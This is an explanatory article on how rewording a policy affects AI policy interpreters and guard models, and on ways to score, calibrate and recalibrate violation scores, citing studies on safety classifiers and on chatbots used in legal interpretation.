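Some instability is understandable when people disagree about a case. Weng and colleagues therefore call a flip unreasonable when it occurs on a clear case under a meaning-preserving rewrite. They report that unreasonable flips made up 18 to 43% of all flips in the four smaller models and 31% in GPT-5.6-sol.

This share is a poor measure of sensitivity to wording because it includes flips that would have occurred between identical runs. It also depends on the choice of cases. For Claude, DeepSeek and GPT-5.6-sol, two thirds of the ASSEBench cases were clear, and three of the five main rewrites preserved the meaning. If flips were random, 2/3 × 3/5 = 40% of them would count as unreasonable. For GPT-5.4-mini, half of the ASSEBench cases were clear, so the figure would be 30%. Only DeepSeek's share, 43%, is higher than its random figure, and only slightly.

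That explains how GPT-5.6-sol can have no excess flips but 31% unreasonable ones. Its decisions on clear cases sometimes change, but they would have changed even if nobody had reworded the policy. This is still a problem for users, because the system may withhold a harmless reply on one run and send it on the next. The remedy is to run the interpreter several times and take the majority decision, since better wording would not help.

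The share also distorts the study's overall grade, the Policy Invariance Score, which runs from 0 to 1. The formula is

score = 1 − 5 × (0.4 × excess flip rate + 0.3 × share of strict-to-lenient flips in the wrong direction + 0.3 × share of unreasonable flips),

with negative excess rates counted as zero and a minimum score of zero. GPT-5.6-sol scores 0.54, below GPT-5.4-mini at 0.70, although it did at least as well on rewording and direction. A model that flipped only once in the whole test, on a clear case after a harmless rewrite, would have a share of 100% and score zero. The separate results that the researchers publish with the score are much more informative than the score itself.

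A better measure is the excess flip rate on clear cases alone, which was 2.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3% for Claude, 3.7% for DeepSeek and about 6.5% for Gemini. For the first three models, the rates on ambiguous cases were within about one percentage point of these. Rewording thus affects cases that people find easy almost as much as cases where a strict and a lenient reader would differ, so a company can't remove the problem by sending only ambiguous cases to human reviewers.

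### Format and order

Even text that is not part of the rule can change a decision. Weng and colleagues added a version number, a review date and similar notes to the policy. This flipped 10.5% of GPT-5.4-mini's decisions, 5.0% of DeepSeek's, 3.5% of Claude's and 2.5% of Gemini's. These figures include chance flips, which could account for all of DeepSeek's, but chance does not explain why 35 of the 43 flips across all four models went from safe to unsafe. Perhaps the notes made the policy look more official and therefore stricter.

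The format of the answer also affects the measured flip rate. The researchers asked for the decision as structured text that software could read, but Gemini often returned text that the software could not parse, which left no decision to compare for 153 of 735 rewrites. Its excess flip rate is 7.6% excluding those cases and 26.6% counting them all as flips. A company running a live system would have to decide whether to send or withhold a reply when the interpreter's answer is unreadable, and that default could easily affect more users than the policy's wording.

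Scoring problems may have inflated earlier reports of instability, including one that formatting changes moved accuracy by up to 76 points. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked whether sensitivity to paraphrase is a real weakness of language models or a product of how they are scored. According to Weng and colleagues, the study found that crude scoring rules can exaggerate this sensitivity, and that it shrinks substantially when another language model grades the answers. For example, a rule that looks for the word "yes" would mark "The claim is covered" wrong.

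### Rewording a legal question

Courts have met the same problem because some judges have asked chatbots what words mean. *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024) concerned whether an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under a contractor's insurance policy. Judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots for the word's ordinary meaning and argued in a separate opinion that they could be useful because they have learned from an enormous range of everyday writing.

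David Hoffman and Yonathan Arbel, who recommended language models for interpreting contracts, tested five contract questions with 20 machine-written paraphrases each. Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) expanded this to 2,000 paraphrases of each question. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports that Choi found considerable sensitivity to wording, which varied with the model, its training and how he processed its output. But a language model wrote his paraphrases too, and some changed the wording substantially, so a different answer was not always a mistake.

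Purushothama and colleagues instead made fixed changes to the wording of a question. They gave 15 models 138 invented insurance disputes based on real policies, and asked whether ordinary speakers of English would think the insurance covered the loss. They asked this in nine ways, keeping the insurance text and the facts the same. Some variants only reversed the order of the answers, from "yes or no" to "no or yes". Others asked whether the person was *not* covered, or whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement.

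The models gave the same answer to all nine versions in only 9 of 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. GPT-4, the strongest model, did so in 5 of 138 disputes. Calculated from the published counts, GPT-4 answered two versions of the same question differently about 31% of the time. This is far more than in Weng and colleagues' study, but the models were older, and Purushothama and colleagues did not subtract flips between identical runs. Some of the questions were also hard to parse. Many people would stumble if asked whether they disagree that John is not covered. Even without the four versions that most often produced the odd answer out, the models gave the same answer to the other five in only 33% of cases.

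Three of the models gave the same answer to all 138 disputes when asked the plain yes-or-no question. Such a model would look perfectly stable in a test that only reworded the insurance policy. The nine variants make the problem visible because "yes" means "covered" in some and "not covered" in others. If a program always answered "yes", or "A" when the options have letters, its answer would mean "covered" in five variants and "not covered" in four. The smallest instruction-tuned Llama model split five to four in 129 of the 138 disputes.

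Purushothama and colleagues also compared the models with 1,338 people who had judged the same disputes, about 30 people per dispute. On the plain question, GPT-4's scores explained 60% of the variation in how many people considered a loss covered. With a cutoff chosen to fit the human answers, the scores predicted the majority's view in 83% of the disputes, while always answering "covered" would have matched it in 61%. In one dispute, a sculptor filled a bathtub with paint, and the tub cracked and leaked. The insurance covered damage from a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4's scores strongly favored coverage, but only 17% of people considered the loss covered.

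### The case for using models anyway

Supporters of model-assisted interpretation reply that the present system is imperfect too. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the insurance study, summarizes Hoffman and Arbel's argument that models need only give more consistent and affordable results than that system does. Eric Martínez tested this by comparing GPT-4's answers with laypeople's on questions from real court cases. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78% of the questions, and on 83% of those with a clear majority. He concludes that models can match ordinary people's views at least as often as the courts do.

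That is a fair comparison for accuracy, and a company choosing between a model and its human reviewers should make it too, but it doesn't address the worry about manipulation. In 133 of the 138 insurance disputes, GPT-4's answer was "covered" for at least one version of the question and "not covered" for at least one other. In any of those disputes, a lawyer who tried all nine versions could have shown the court only an answer that helped the client. A company that grades its own chatbot could similarly try several wordings of its safety policy and report only the result with the fewest violations.

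In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue that models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers, because their answers are not always consistent and because even a consistent answer may not measure what ordinary people mean by a word. More stable models would address only the first problem.

The second objection also applies to *LLMs Are Bad Judges. So Use a Classifier Instead* (Kieffaber, 2025), which accepts Choi's findings but proposes replacing the language model with a classifier called Arbitrus. Arbitrus gave perfectly consistent answers in a smaller version of Choi's test, but its developers ran the test, and a program that always answers "covered" would be just as consistent. The paper does say that a judge's consistency should be "amendable", so the classifier should change its answers when the law changes. Testing it on an edited law would show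 whether it does.

### Whether stronger models solve the problem

More capable models seem less affected by rewording. GPT-5.6-sol had no excess flips, and in a follow-up to the insurance study, GPT-5 with reasoning was relatively stable across versions of the question. But Weng and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-sol only on their first policy. GPT-5.4-mini looked nearly as stable on that policy, then had the highest excess flip rate on the second. They calculated that reliably detecting an excess of three points takes about 477 cases, and GPT-5.6-sol judged 200. They also did not test Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, and both of their policies were short compared with real ones that have hundreds of clauses.

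Other kinds of error have not shrunk in the same way. GPT-5.6-sol changed its answer between identical runs about as often as GPT-5.4-mini did. In the insurance follow-up, GPT-5 with reasoning still did not match human judgments well, although its answers no longer depended much on how the researchers asked.

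## What a violation score measures

A violation score between 0 and 1 can mean the probability that a case violates the policy, the seriousness of the violation, or the share of readers who would call the case a violation. This ambiguity can make the score hard to use even when the interpreter reads every wording of the policy the same way. The invented figures below show how much the three quantities can differ for three replies under the medical-advice policy, with a physician's judgment as the reference label.

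| Reply | Probability of violation | Seriousness if it is one | Share of readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop a small blister with a needle (no mention of cleaning it) | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Stop your allergy tablets now that the pollen season is over | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| A healthy adult can take 2,400 mg of ibuprofen a day for a few days | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.65 |

The allergy tablets are almost certainly antihistamines, which are safe to stop. But a few people take steroid tablets for long periods, and stopping those suddenly can be fatal.

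Suppose the company withholds replies that score 0.7 or more because it believes the score measures seriousness, when the interpreter is returning a probability. The system withholds the blister reply and sends the tablet reply without any check. The company would have accepted a small risk of an infected blister, but would have wanted someone to ask which tablets the user takes.

The share of readers who say "violation" is the probability that one randomly chosen reader says it, so it is easy to mistake for the probability of a violation. The two are equal if the reference label is a single random reader's answer, but they can differ under other labels. If 65% of readers object to the ibuprofen reply, the majority of a three-person panel will call it a violation 72% of the time, and the majority of a very large panel will practically always do so. A company that uses majority labels but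 applies a cutoff of 0.7 to the share would therefore send a reply that its own standard forbids. If a physician supplies the label, the share does not determine the probability.

Researchers have read the widely used toxicity score from Google's Perspective API in all three ways. The API will shut down after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) takes a score of 0.8 to mean that about 80% of users would judge the content toxic. That fits the training labels. According to *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023), a comment that 6 of 10 raters called toxic got the label 0.6. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) treats the score as the probability that a text is toxic, on the grounds that the model is calibrated. In *Characterization of Political Polarized Users Attacked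 by Language Toxicity on Twitter* (2024), a higher score means a more toxic text. Under this third reading, a mild insult that everyone recognizes would count as worse than a veiled threat that half the readers miss.

Google scores the probability and severity of harm separately for its Gemini models. In a sample output in Google's *Safety and content filters*, a blocked response has a probability of 0.95 and a severity of 0.43 for dangerous content. By default, the programming interface described there blocks a response if either score reaches the level the developer chose, while the web console uses only probability. Google's *Safety settings*, written for another version of the service, also describes blocking by probability alone. It warns that "The robot punched me" might have a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", which readers may consider more severe.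 A developer who chooses to block "medium and above" can therefore get different decisions depending on the Google product.

### Getting a score out of a model

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Before each token it computes a number called a logit for every token it could write next, and a higher logit means a higher probability. To get a violation score, a developer asks for a one-word answer, "safe" or "unsafe", and reads the logits of those two words at the point where the answer begins. If *u* is the logit of "unsafe" and *s* the logit of "safe",

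score = exp(*u*) / [exp(*u*) + exp(*s*)].

Logits of 3.1 and 1.5 give 0.83, the score of the reply that recommended an adult dose for a toddler. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) applied this formula to existing safety models, but they intend their own model's 0-to-100 score to reflect severity.

This method takes the least compute because the model runs once and writes almost nothing. But some commercial services do not give developers the token probabilities, and the formula leaves out every other word the model could have written. If a model gives "unsafe" a probability of 5% and "safe" 1%, with the other 94% on the opening words of an explanation, the score is also 0.83. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) avoided the second problem in *Reasoning's Razor*, a study from Apple, by writing the beginning of the answer themselves, up to the point where only the label could follow.

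A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence, for example as a number from 0 to 100. "Unsafe, 90" becomes a score of 0.90 and "safe, 90" becomes 0.10. This works with any model and requires a few extra words. Its main weakness is that models tend to reuse a few round numbers, so many replies get the same score. Suppose the highest score an interpreter gives is 0.95, and it gives this to 120 of the 200 violating replies and 300 of the 9,800 permitted ones. A company that tolerates a false-alarm rate of 1% can accept 98 false alarms. A cutoff of 0.95 produces 300, and any higher cutoff flags nothing, so the company can't catch any violations without exceeding its limit.

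Chegini and colleagues saw this when they measured what share of violations QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, caught at a false-alarm rate of 1%. With reasoning turned off, the model caught 30.6% on average when scored by token probabilities and 10.0% when scored by its stated confidence. Using stated confidence, it caught none on five of the nine test sets. The two kinds of score ranked cases similarly overall, with a rank correlation above 0.8, so a good overall ranking did not guarantee that the highest scores would be usable.

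Running the interpreter several times on the same reply and taking the share of runs that return "violation" also gives a score without access to probabilities. This takes a lot of compute, since 20 runs on each of the 10,000 replies means 200,000 runs, and the score is still imprecise. If the model returns "violation" 80% of the time in the long run, 20 runs can easily give anything from 65% to 95%. The score also measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a model that always misinterprets the same exception will score such cases at exactly 0 or 1.

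Finally, a developer can break the policy into smaller yes-or-no questions and add up the answers. For the medical policy, the interpreter might check whether a reply names a medicine, names a dose, exceeds the limit for the user's age, discourages seeing a doctor, or leaves out warning signs. This requires five short judgments per reply, and a reviewer can see where each point came from. But a plain sum treats all the questions as equally important. A reply that gives an adult dose for a toddler and a full list of warning signs gets three points out of five, the same as a harmless reply that repeats the adult dose from the package and lists no warning signs. Naming a medicine and naming a dose also overlap, so the sum partly double-counts them. The company can correct for these problems by fitting weights to labeled cases, but until it does, a score of three out of five is neither a 60%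 probability of a violation nor a measure of seriousness.

### Why reasoning spoils token probabilities

Many newer safety models write out their reasoning before the verdict, and each token's probability depends on all the text before it, including that reasoning. If the reasoning concludes that a dose is dangerous for a toddler, "unsafe" is almost certain to follow, whether the case was easy or close. The probability of "unsafe" then measures whether the verdict fits the reasoning, and is only weak evidence that the reasoning is right.

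Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, measured the effect in a reasoning guard, a safety model with about 3 billion parameters that judges text and images. Nearly all of its scores (99.8%) were at zero or one, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall when the false-alarm rate was limited to 1%. Na's alternative, ResponseGuard, has about 2 billion parameters and computes a score in one pass without generating text. It took 68 milliseconds per verdict, while the reasoning guard took about 10 seconds. Its F1 was slightly higher on harmful responses (77.3% against 76.6%) but lower on harmful requests (75.9% against 78.7%), mostly because of the images.

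The paper tests only one family of reasoning guards, and the two designs differ in more than reasoning. A companion paper, *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026), compares text-only models at the same false-alarm rate. It reports a recall of 44.8% for LeanGuard, a small classifier that does not reason, and 10.1% for a reasoning guard. At those recall rates, with 98 false alarms allowed among the 10,000 medical replies, LeanGuard would catch about 90 of the 200 violations and the reasoning guard about 20.

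Chegini and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running the same models with and without reasoning. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a Llama model trained for safety classification had a recall of 40.0% without reasoning and 13.8% with it. At the ordinary cutoff of 0.5, the reasoning version caught 76.9% of violations and flagged 15.3% of permitted cases. Many of its false alarms scored almost as high as its correct flags, so raising the cutoff could not separate them well. Reaching a 1% false-alarm rate meant keeping only about one false alarm in fifteen. If all the flagged cases had been exactly tied, this would also have kept only about one correct flag in fifteen, for a recall of roughly 5%. Recalibration cannot break such ties because it converts equal raw scores into equal calibrated scores.

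The evidence conflicts on when the verdict becomes settled. Chegini and colleagues interrupted models after each token of reasoning and read the score. For one harmless input, the probability of "unsafe" climbed from 9% to 99%, and the average score across false alarms also rose steadily. That average exaggerates the effect, since a case counts as a false alarm only if its score ends up high. Na estimated the verdict from a reasoning guard's internal activity and found a confidence of about 0.67 both early in the reasoning and at the end, which suggests that the verdict was fixed before the model wrote anything. But this is an average, which can stay flat while confidence rises in some cases and falls in others. On either account, the score after the reasoning is of little use for setting a strict cutoff.

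### Scores that still work

The simplest remedy is to read the token probabilities before the model reasons. Chegini and colleagues did this by giving reasoning models an empty reasoning section. Skipping the reasoning generally reduced accuracy at the ordinary cutoff, however. Reasoning may matter more for long policies with many exceptions, where Na also expects it to help.

Running the reasoning several times and counting the verdicts might keep its benefits, but most scores from the guard in the ResponseGuard study would still bunch near 0 or 1. When Na reran that guard's reasoning on the same text, two runs gave different verdicts only 2.5% of the time. If the guard's chance of returning a "violation" verdict on a text is between 10% and 90%, two independent runs disagree at least 18% of the time. At most 2.5 / 18, or about 14%, of the texts could therefore have scores in that range.

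Averaging the scores from before and after the reasoning is more promising. Chegini and colleagues tried this on a related task, detecting answers that the source material does not support. On questions about COVID-19, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, QwQ-32B caught 26.6% of such answers without reasoning, 70.6% with it, and 79.2% when the two scores were averaged. Reasoning helped here because the model rarely raised false alarms on this test set. For safety classification, they also told the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain. This raised QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1%, but scoring without reasoning still did better across the test sets.

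A two-stage system like OpenAI's also avoids the problem, if a single-pass model scores every reply and sends only those with middling scores to a reasoning model or a person. The reasoning model then only has to answer yes or no, so its unusable scores don't matter. When ResponseGuard handed off the half of cases it was least confident about, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%.

### Right order, wrong numbers

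An interpreter can rank replies correctly and still score them too high or too low. If it halves all its scores, the ranking stays the same, but the toddler reply drops from 0.83 to 0.415 and a cutoff of 0.7 no longer catches anything. If it instead scores all 10,000 replies at 0.02, its scores match the base rate exactly but don't distinguish one reply from another.

Ranking is enough if the company only wants to review the 100 worst replies, but applying a fixed cutoff or reporting the share of replies above it also depends on the scores' actual values. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, tested how much this matters when language models grade workplace tasks. People with experience in the relevant occupations had rated AI-written responses from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant usable without edits. Unlike with a violation score, higher is better here. In the paper's example,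 a worker rates five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a model rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The order is identical, but at a cutoff of 7 the worker accepts three summaries and the model accepts none.

Lyu and Thompson compared 33 combinations of model and prompting method on 4,501 ratings. All ranked responses better than chance, and 25 ordered at least 60% of pairs as the workers did, with half credit for ties. But they rated anywhere from 3.0% to 97.9% of responses acceptable, compared with 61.1% for the workers. Claude Opus 4.7 and a fine-tuned Qwen model ranked responses almost equally well, but Claude accepted 3% of them and Qwen about 90%.

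Averaging several runs did not solve the problem, just as majority voting does not correct a shift that all readers share. One Qwen setup scored responses 1.58 points below the workers on average, and the mean of five runs was still 1.54 points too low.

Correcting the average score may not correct the share of cases above a cutoff, because that share also depends on how widely the scores spread around the average. Suppose an interpreter scores all 200 violating medical replies at 0.30 and all 9,800 permitted ones at about 0.014. Its average is 0.02, which matches the base rate, and it ranks every violating reply above every permitted one, but no reply reaches a cutoff of 0.7. In the workplace study, GPT-OSS-120B's average was only 0.12 points above the workers', but its scores were bunched more tightly near the cutoff of 7, and it accepted 78.4% of responses.

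Lyu and Thompson also adjusted each model's scores to predict the workers' ratings as closely as possible. This removed nearly all the error in the average, but the typical error in the acceptance share was still 10.7 percentage points. The models explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings, so the best prediction for most responses was close to the workers' average of 6.97. The predictions would have had a standard deviation of at most √0.085 × 1.94, or about 0.57 points, compared with 1.94 for the real ratings. Because so many predictions were close to 7, small differences determined which responses counted as acceptable.

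Scoring several responses together caused a different problem. The fine-tuned Qwen model ordered 59.6% of pairs correctly when it scored responses one at a time, and 65.8% when it saw worked examples and scored all the responses to a task together. But the correlation between its average score for each occupation and the workers' average fell from 0.25 to 0.09, probably because its scores had become relative to the other responses in the prompt. The correlation fell similarly with new tasks and workers. The other models tested showed no clear decline, but a company that has its interpreter score medical replies in batches should still check whether a reply's score changes with the rest of its batch.

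Each response had only one rating, and the workers may have been lenient, so these results do not establish that the models were wrong and the workers right. They do show that a company should choose an interpreter by its accuracy on the quantity the company plans to use. When Lyu and Thompson picked the model with the best ranking on half of the tasks, its acceptance share on the other half was off by 10.5 points on average. Picking the model with the most accurate acceptance share reduced that error to 5.8 points and barely worsened the ranking, while picking the model with the most accurate average score increased the error to 17.3 points.

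The repair that worked converted each score directly into the probability that a worker would accept the response. The average of these probabilities was within 0.1 points of the workers' overall acceptance rate. However, assigning that overall rate to every response did equally well, so matching the average is no evidence that a model can tell which responses are acceptable.

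## Calibration of violation scores

A company that wants violation scores to work as probabilities can check them against reference labels. Let *S* be the score of a reply, and let *Y* be 1 if the label is "violation" and 0 if it isn't. The scores are calibrated if

P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*) = *s*

for every score *s* that the interpreter gives. For example, 80% of the replies scored 0.8 violate the policy. The condition is about groups of replies, so one harmless reply with a score of 0.8 proves nothing. It also holds only for particular traffic and a particular source of labels. An interpreter can be well calibrated on a health chatbot's replies and badly calibrated on a cooking chatbot's.

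### Measuring calibration error

Few replies get exactly the same score, so evaluators sort scores into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compare the average score in each bin with the share of violations there. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |average score in bin − share of violations in bin|.

Suppose an interpreter gives 100 replies a score of 0.9, and 70 of them violate the policy. It gives another 100 replies a score of 0.2, and 10 of them violate the policy. The scores exceed the violation rates by 0.2 and 0.1, and each bin holds half of the replies, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15.

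Many studies instead compare the model's confidence in its decisions with the share of decisions that are correct. Confidence is *s* if the model flags a case and 1 − *s* if it passes the case. The earlier example gives an error of 0.15 on both measures, but they can differ. Suppose 80 of 100 replies scored 0.9 are violations, and none of 100 replies scored 0.1 are. All 200 decisions have 90% confidence and 180 are correct, so the confidence error is zero. The error of the violation scores is 0.10 because the scores are too high in both groups, a bias toward strictness that the confidence measure doesn't detect.

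Small samples inflate ECE. If a bin holds 20 cases and the true share of violations is 80%, the observed share will differ from it by about 7 percentage points on average, even when the scores are perfectly calibrated.

When violations are rare, ECE can also be low despite large errors in the high scores, where errors matter most. Suppose an interpreter scores 9,800 of the 10,000 medical replies at 0.01, and 98 of those (1%) are violations. It scores the other 200 at 0.9, but only 102 of those (51%) are violations. The ECE is still only about 0.008, because those 200 replies are just 2% of the total. A company that acts on high scores should check their calibration separately.

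### Calibrated but useless scores

Scoring all 10,000 replies at 0.02, the base rate, gives an ECE of zero but doesn't help to decide which replies to withhold. Evaluators therefore also report the Brier score or log loss, which compare each score with its own label:

Brier score = average of (*s* − *y*)²,

log loss = average of −[*y* ln *s* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *s*)].

Lower is better for both. If the true probability of a violation is *q*, the expected Brier score for a reply is

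*q*(1 − *s*)² + (1 − *q*)*s*² = (*s* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term on the right is zero only if *s* equals *q*, so the true probability is always the best score to give. Statisticians call such measures strictly proper, and log loss is one too. The second term is the uncertainty that remains, and it shrinks as the interpreter gets better at separating violations from permitted replies. Here are the results for the 200 replies in the first example, 40% of which are violations:

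| Scores for the two groups | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.2 (original) | 0.15 | 0.175 | 0.563 |
| 0.7 and 0.1 (calibrated) | 0 | 0.150 | 0.468 |
| 0.4 for every reply | 0 | 0.240 | 0.673 |

By ECE, the constant is as good as the calibrated scores and better than the original ones. The other two measures put it last.

Log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. A violating reply scored 0.001 has a log loss of 6.9, while the Brier score of a single reply can't exceed 1. Both measures need a baseline, especially when violations are rare. On the medical replies, giving every reply a score of 0.02 yields a Brier score of 0.0196, so an interpreter with a Brier score of 0.018 is only about 8% better.

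### Three ways to recalibrate

Recalibration uses labeled cases to fit a function that converts raw scores into calibrated ones. Two of the three common methods work on the logarithm of the odds, logit(*s*) = ln[*s* / (1 − *s*)], and then convert the result back to a probability with the inverse function σ.

Temperature scaling fits one number, *T*:

new score = σ(logit(*s*) / *T*).

A temperature above 1 pulls every score toward 0.5, which corrects overconfidence. With *T* = 2, the odds for a score of 0.9 fall from 9 to 3, so the score becomes 0.75. A score of 0.5 never moves, so decisions at a cutoff of 0.5 stay the same. Changing the temperature can't correct scores that are all too high. In the first example, the temperature with the lowest log loss is about 1.5. It lowers 0.9 to 0.81, which helps, but it also raises 0.2 to 0.28, even though only 10% of the replies scored 0.2 are violations.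 The ECE stays at about 0.15.

Platt scaling fits two numbers, *a* and *b*:

new score = σ(*a* × logit(*s*) + *b*).

Adding *b* can move all the scores up or down. With *a* = 0.85 and *b* = −1.02, the scores in the example become the correct values, 0.7 and 0.1.

Isotonic regression finds the never-decreasing function that best fits the data, without assuming a formula. The function usually looks like a staircase. If 30% of the replies scored 0.6 are violations but only 20% of those scored 0.7 are, and the two groups are the same size, it gives both a probability of 0.25.

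Temperature scaling never changes the ranking of cases, and neither does Platt scaling if *a* is positive. If *a* is zero, every case gets the same score, and if it is negative, the ranking reverses. Isotonic regression can't reverse the order of two cases, but it gives all cases on the same step the same score, so no cutoff can separate them. Even a good recalibration therefore doesn't make an interpreter better at telling violations from non-violations. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 recalibration methods for models that rate text from 1 to 5. The median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 before and after recalibration.

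More flexible calibration methods need more labels. A few dozen can be enough to estimate a single temperature reasonably well, while isotonic regression needs enough labels in every part of the score range. The main constraint is usually the number of labels in the rarer class. A random sample of 500 medical replies would contain about 10 violations, which is very few for isotonic regression. The company can label extra high-scoring replies without distorting the result, because calibration estimates the share of violations at each score. Adding known violations from an archive would distort the result because it raises that share.

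Recalibration can also change which interpreters are worth keeping. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, studied panels of models that pick the better of two replies. A panel of only the five most accurate models had a log loss 19 to 123% higher than the full panel, depending on the test set, when both were recalibrated the same way. A model that is right 30% of the time can be as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, once labels show that its answers should be reversed. But Li's proof assumes that the models make independent errors, and the tests did not involve applying a policy.

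### Guard models

Guard models (language models trained to classify content as safe or unsafe) tend to be overconfident. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine of them on 12 public test sets, measuring each model's confidence in its safe-or-unsafe decision. Average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 14.4% to 28.5% on user requests and from 11.4% to 28.0% on chatbot replies. Several models, including WildGuard, made most of their predictions with more than 90% confidence.

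Guard models that classified well were not always well calibrated. On requests designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. Its calibration also depended on which chatbot wrote the reply. On adversarial requests, its ECE was 9.2% for replies from Qwen and 37.3% for replies from Koala. A company that replaces its chatbot may therefore have to recalibrate its existing guard model.

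Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature for each model on one test set, XSTest, and used it on the other test sets. On chatbot replies, this lowered the average ECE of eight models by 0.5 to 3.3 points, but it raised the ECE of MD-Judge, which had been the best calibrated, from 11.4% to 14.5%.

Contextual calibration, which needs no labels, gives the model an empty input and uses its answer to correct for bias in its scores. WildGuard, for example, rated a single space 99.5% likely to be safe. In tests, the correction helped five of six models on user requests but raised WildGuard's expected calibration error (ECE) from 14.4% to 24.1%. On chatbot replies, it made calibration worse for most models and raised MD-Judge's ECE by almost 22 points.

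Newer guard models are still miscalibrated. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.0875. Qwen3Guard classified well but had a much higher ECE and made more mistakes with over 90% confidence. *CorrectGuard* (2026) instead uses a second model to estimate whether a guard model's decision is correct. On datasets the second model had not seen, even the best pairing of the two models had an ECE of 0.206.

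### Overconfidence and error direction

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combined seven public safety test sets into about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, and had general-purpose models and guard models judge every item. The table shows the results for the general-purpose models. Its last two columns give the best temperature and the ECE on held-out items after applying it.

| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | ECE | ECE, harmful items | ECE, benign items | Temperature | ECE after |
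|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 0.168 | 0.073 | 0.264 | 6.2 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 0.195 | 0.250 | 0.139 | 8.1 | 0.051 |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 0.197 | 0.085 | 0.322 | 5.7 | 0.035 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 0.127 | 0.310 | 0.063 | 2.7 | 0.048 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 0.368 | 0.030 | 0.730 | 9.0 | 0.118 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% | 0.126 | 0.080 | 0.172 | 5.9 | 0.038 |

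Hu ranks only the first five models because the largest model ran under mixed settings. The ECE of these five ranges from 0.127 to 0.368. OLMo has the lowest ECE but misses more than half of the harmful items. Llama flags 85% of the benign ones.

The difference between Llama's ECE on harmful items (0.030) and on benign ones (0.730) mostly reflects its error rates. Llama is right about only 15% of benign items while being roughly 88% confident. Even perfectly calibrated scores would have nonzero ECE when split by true label. If 80% of the items scored 0.8 are harmful, the decision to flag them has 80% confidence, but it is correct for all of the harmful items and none of the benign ones. The gap between confidence and accuracy is then 0.2 for harmful items and 0.8 for benign ones. Splitting ECE this way helps show the direction of a model's errors, but the miss and false-alarm rates already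 show that.

Temperature scaling reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The raw scores were so extreme that Llama needed a temperature of 9, which turns a score of 0.99 into 0.62. After scaling, Llama still flags 85% of benign items at a cutoff of 0.5 and has the highest ECE of the six, probably because a temperature cannot correct its bias toward flagging. Hu also fitted and tested the temperatures on the same mix of test sets, which is much easier than fitting them on one kind of material and applying them to another.

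The four guard models had lower false-alarm rates than the general-purpose average of 33%, and lower ECE. Two of them missed many harmful items. Llama Guard 3 missed 35%, and ShieldGemma, whose own policy covers only four kinds of harm, missed 50%. The general-purpose models in the table are fairly small and old. GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model that Hu tested for reference, had an ECE of 0.146 and missed 25% of harmful items.

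Hu also reworded the instructions for four of the models on three test sets. The more common type of error, false alarms or misses, stayed the same in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test set, but the error rates changed a lot. Llama's false-alarm rate on XSTest fell from 97% to 49%, and OLMo's miss rate on a test of moral judgments fell from 80% to 50%. Replacing the answer letters with "flag" and "do not flag" changed the more common error in four combinations. On the moral judgments, Gemma's miss rate rose from 6% to 46%. These changes are far larger than the variation between repeated runs, so a company has to recalibrate after any edit to its prompt, even one that should not matter.

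### One question in fifteen wordings

*Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (Weng, Li and Martin, 2026) measured how much wording affects the score itself. (This study, led by Charles Weng, is separate from the rewording tests by Weng, Feng and Xie.) Seven models with 4 to 30 billion parameters judged images from UnsafeBench and image-text pairs from HoliSafe-Bench. The researchers asked the same question in 15 ways and read the probabilities of "U" for unsafe and "S" for safe at the first word of the answer. Some wordings allowed only the letter, while others allowed a short explanation after it.

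For a typical case, the 15 scores had a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and test set. With an average score of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, one wording could easily give 0.4 and another 0.8. The permitted answer format explained only 13% of the variance, and the rest came from differences in phrasing within each format. Error rates were higher for cases whose scores varied more. For Qwen3-VL-8B on HoliSafe-Bench, the error rate was 15% in the most stable tenth of cases and 53% in the least stable tenth.

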